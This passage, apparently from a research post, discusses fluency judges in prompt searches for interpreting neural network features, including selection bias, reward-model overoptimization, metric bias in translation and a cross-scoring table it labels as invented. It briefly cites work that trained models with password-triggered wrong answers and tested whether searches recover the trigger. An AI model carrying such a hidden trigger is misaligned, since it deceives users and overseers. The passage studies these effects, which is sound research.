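The match between the prior and the studied network also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator to reconstruct images from the activations of the network CaffeNet. The pictures looked best for CaffeNet and worse for networks with less similar designs. Nguyen and colleagues note that those networks are also deeper, which could explain the difference by making the search harder. Better-looking pictures therefore don't prove that a closely matched prior describes the neurons more accurately.

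Newer work leaves the question open. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized features of image-generating diffusion models, starting from either random noise or a prior produced by steering the feature. The prior gave better results for all 12 features compared. Random starts led to noise or fragments, while the prior led to pictures of things such as feathers, wood texture and flowers. The prior may have contributed some of what makes these pictures recognizable.

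#### Separating the judge's words from the feature's

Text makes one test easier, because a researcher can delete a single token and measure the activation again. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 208 garbled ten-token prompts, each of which makes Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They removed tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts and removed roughly a fifth of all tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar material made up 46.6% of the removed tokens but only 24.1% of the tokens that remained.

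The same procedure would show which words in a fluent prompt are needed to activate the feature. If the feature activates just as strongly without "My father" and "at the dinner table", those words probably come from the judge's preferences or the proposals. The remaining words may be harder to read on their own, so a researcher could show the full prompt with the necessary words highlighted.

Researchers could also adapt Nguyen and colleagues' test to text by training a model to react to a known trigger and checking which judge leads the search to it. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers after a password. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". EPO and GCG differ in more than the fluency penalty, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the judge. Researchers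 could measure that effect by running EPO with two different judges on the same models.

### Why the search's own score is weak evidence

Suppose a search compares 1,000 equally natural candidates, and a perfect judge would give each of them 5 nats. The actual judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The most favorable of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, or 1.6 nats. The winner therefore scores about 3.4 nats, better than the Pile average of 3.7, even though it is no more natural than the other 999.

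If a second judge makes unrelated errors, it will give the winner about 5 nats. If its errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with the first judge's errors, the expected score is

5 − 1.6ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the second judge gives 4.2 nats, and with 0.9 it gives about 3.5. A held-out judge, one that the search did not use, is therefore useful as a check only if its errors differ from those of the search judge.

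The candidates in a real search aren't independent or equally natural, so the exact numbers will differ. But the bias still grows as the search tries more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the most favorable error in the example would average 1.9 nats.

Text can also get worse while its score improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer. A "gold" reward model stood in for people and supplied the ratings used to train a proxy reward model. The study then optimized language models' answers against the proxy, by training or selection, and checked them with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then fell as the optimized model moved further from the original. A fluency penalty could likewise improve text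 at first by removing gibberish, then make it worse by rewarding repetition.

#### Evidence from machine translation

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each source text and used an automatic quality metric to pick one. They then used every metric to judge the selected translations. The baseline was greedy decoding, which does not use a quality metric to choose its output.

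MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and BLEURT are neural networks that estimate translation quality, while chrF counts character sequences shared with a reference translation. A lower score is better for MetricX, and a higher score is better for the other three.

| Translation picked by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
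| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's scores were highest for the translations selected with it. Translations selected with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL also scored above the greedy translations on the other metric. Despite this agreement, the same translations scored much lower on chrF, and human raters found no overall improvement over greedy decoding when selection used a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selecting by these metrics may have favored fluent but inaccurate translations.

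Picking translations by their average rank across several metrics did better, and the best combination of metrics significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings. This supports using several judges during a prompt search too, although translation quality includes accuracy to a source text, which a prompt doesn't have.

ContextBench uses cross-entropy to decide which outputs are fluent enough, but EPO already lowers cross-entropy during the search, so passing that filter is weak evidence that the prompts read naturally. The human ratings from the story task are better evidence, because the search could not optimize for them.

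### A cross-scoring table for prompt search

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Kovacs and colleagues' for optimized prompts. It would need two searches that differ only in the judge, with the same features, starting prompts and number of candidates. Both judges and a group of people would then score the prompts from both searches. The following results are invented:

| Prompts found with | Cross-entropy under A | Cross-entropy under B | Human rating, 0 to 5 |
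|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Judge B | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Each judge scores the prompts found with it as more fluent than those found with the other judge, by 1.1 nats for judge A and 1.5 nats for judge B. A researcher who looked at only one judge's scores would conclude that searching with that judge produces more fluent prompts.

The two differences can be separated into a bonus that each judge gives to its own prompts and a real difference in predictability between the two sets. If the bonus is the same for both judges, it is the average of the two differences:

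(1.1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.3 nats

The remaining difference is half the gap between them:

(1.5 − 1.1) / 2 = 0.2 nats

Judge B's prompts are therefore slightly more predictable once the bonus is removed. This calculation also cancels out any constant difference in how harshly the judges score. It can't detect a mistake that both judges share, such as a preference for repetition, so the table needs human ratings. In this example, people also prefer judge B's prompts.

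The comparison is fair only if the prompts activate the feature to a similar degree. If judge B imposed a weaker penalty, its prompts would be more activating and less fluent, and the table would mix the effect of the judge with the effect of λ. One solution is to set a target activation for each feature, such as that of its strongest dataset passage, and run each search with several values of λ. Among the prompts from each search that reach the target, the researcher would take the one with the lowest cross-entropy under that search's judge.

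Some searches will not reach the target. Leaving out the features where this happens could hide a real disadvantage of one judge, so the researcher should report how often the search failed with each judge. Each feature also needs several runs, because EPO's results vary so much between runs that a single run could easily make either judge look better.

Adding a third judge from another model family would help, because neither search would have optimized its score. If it agreed with the human ratings across many features, researchers could use it to check later searches when they can't recruit raters. It would only work as a check if those searches didn't optimize its score.
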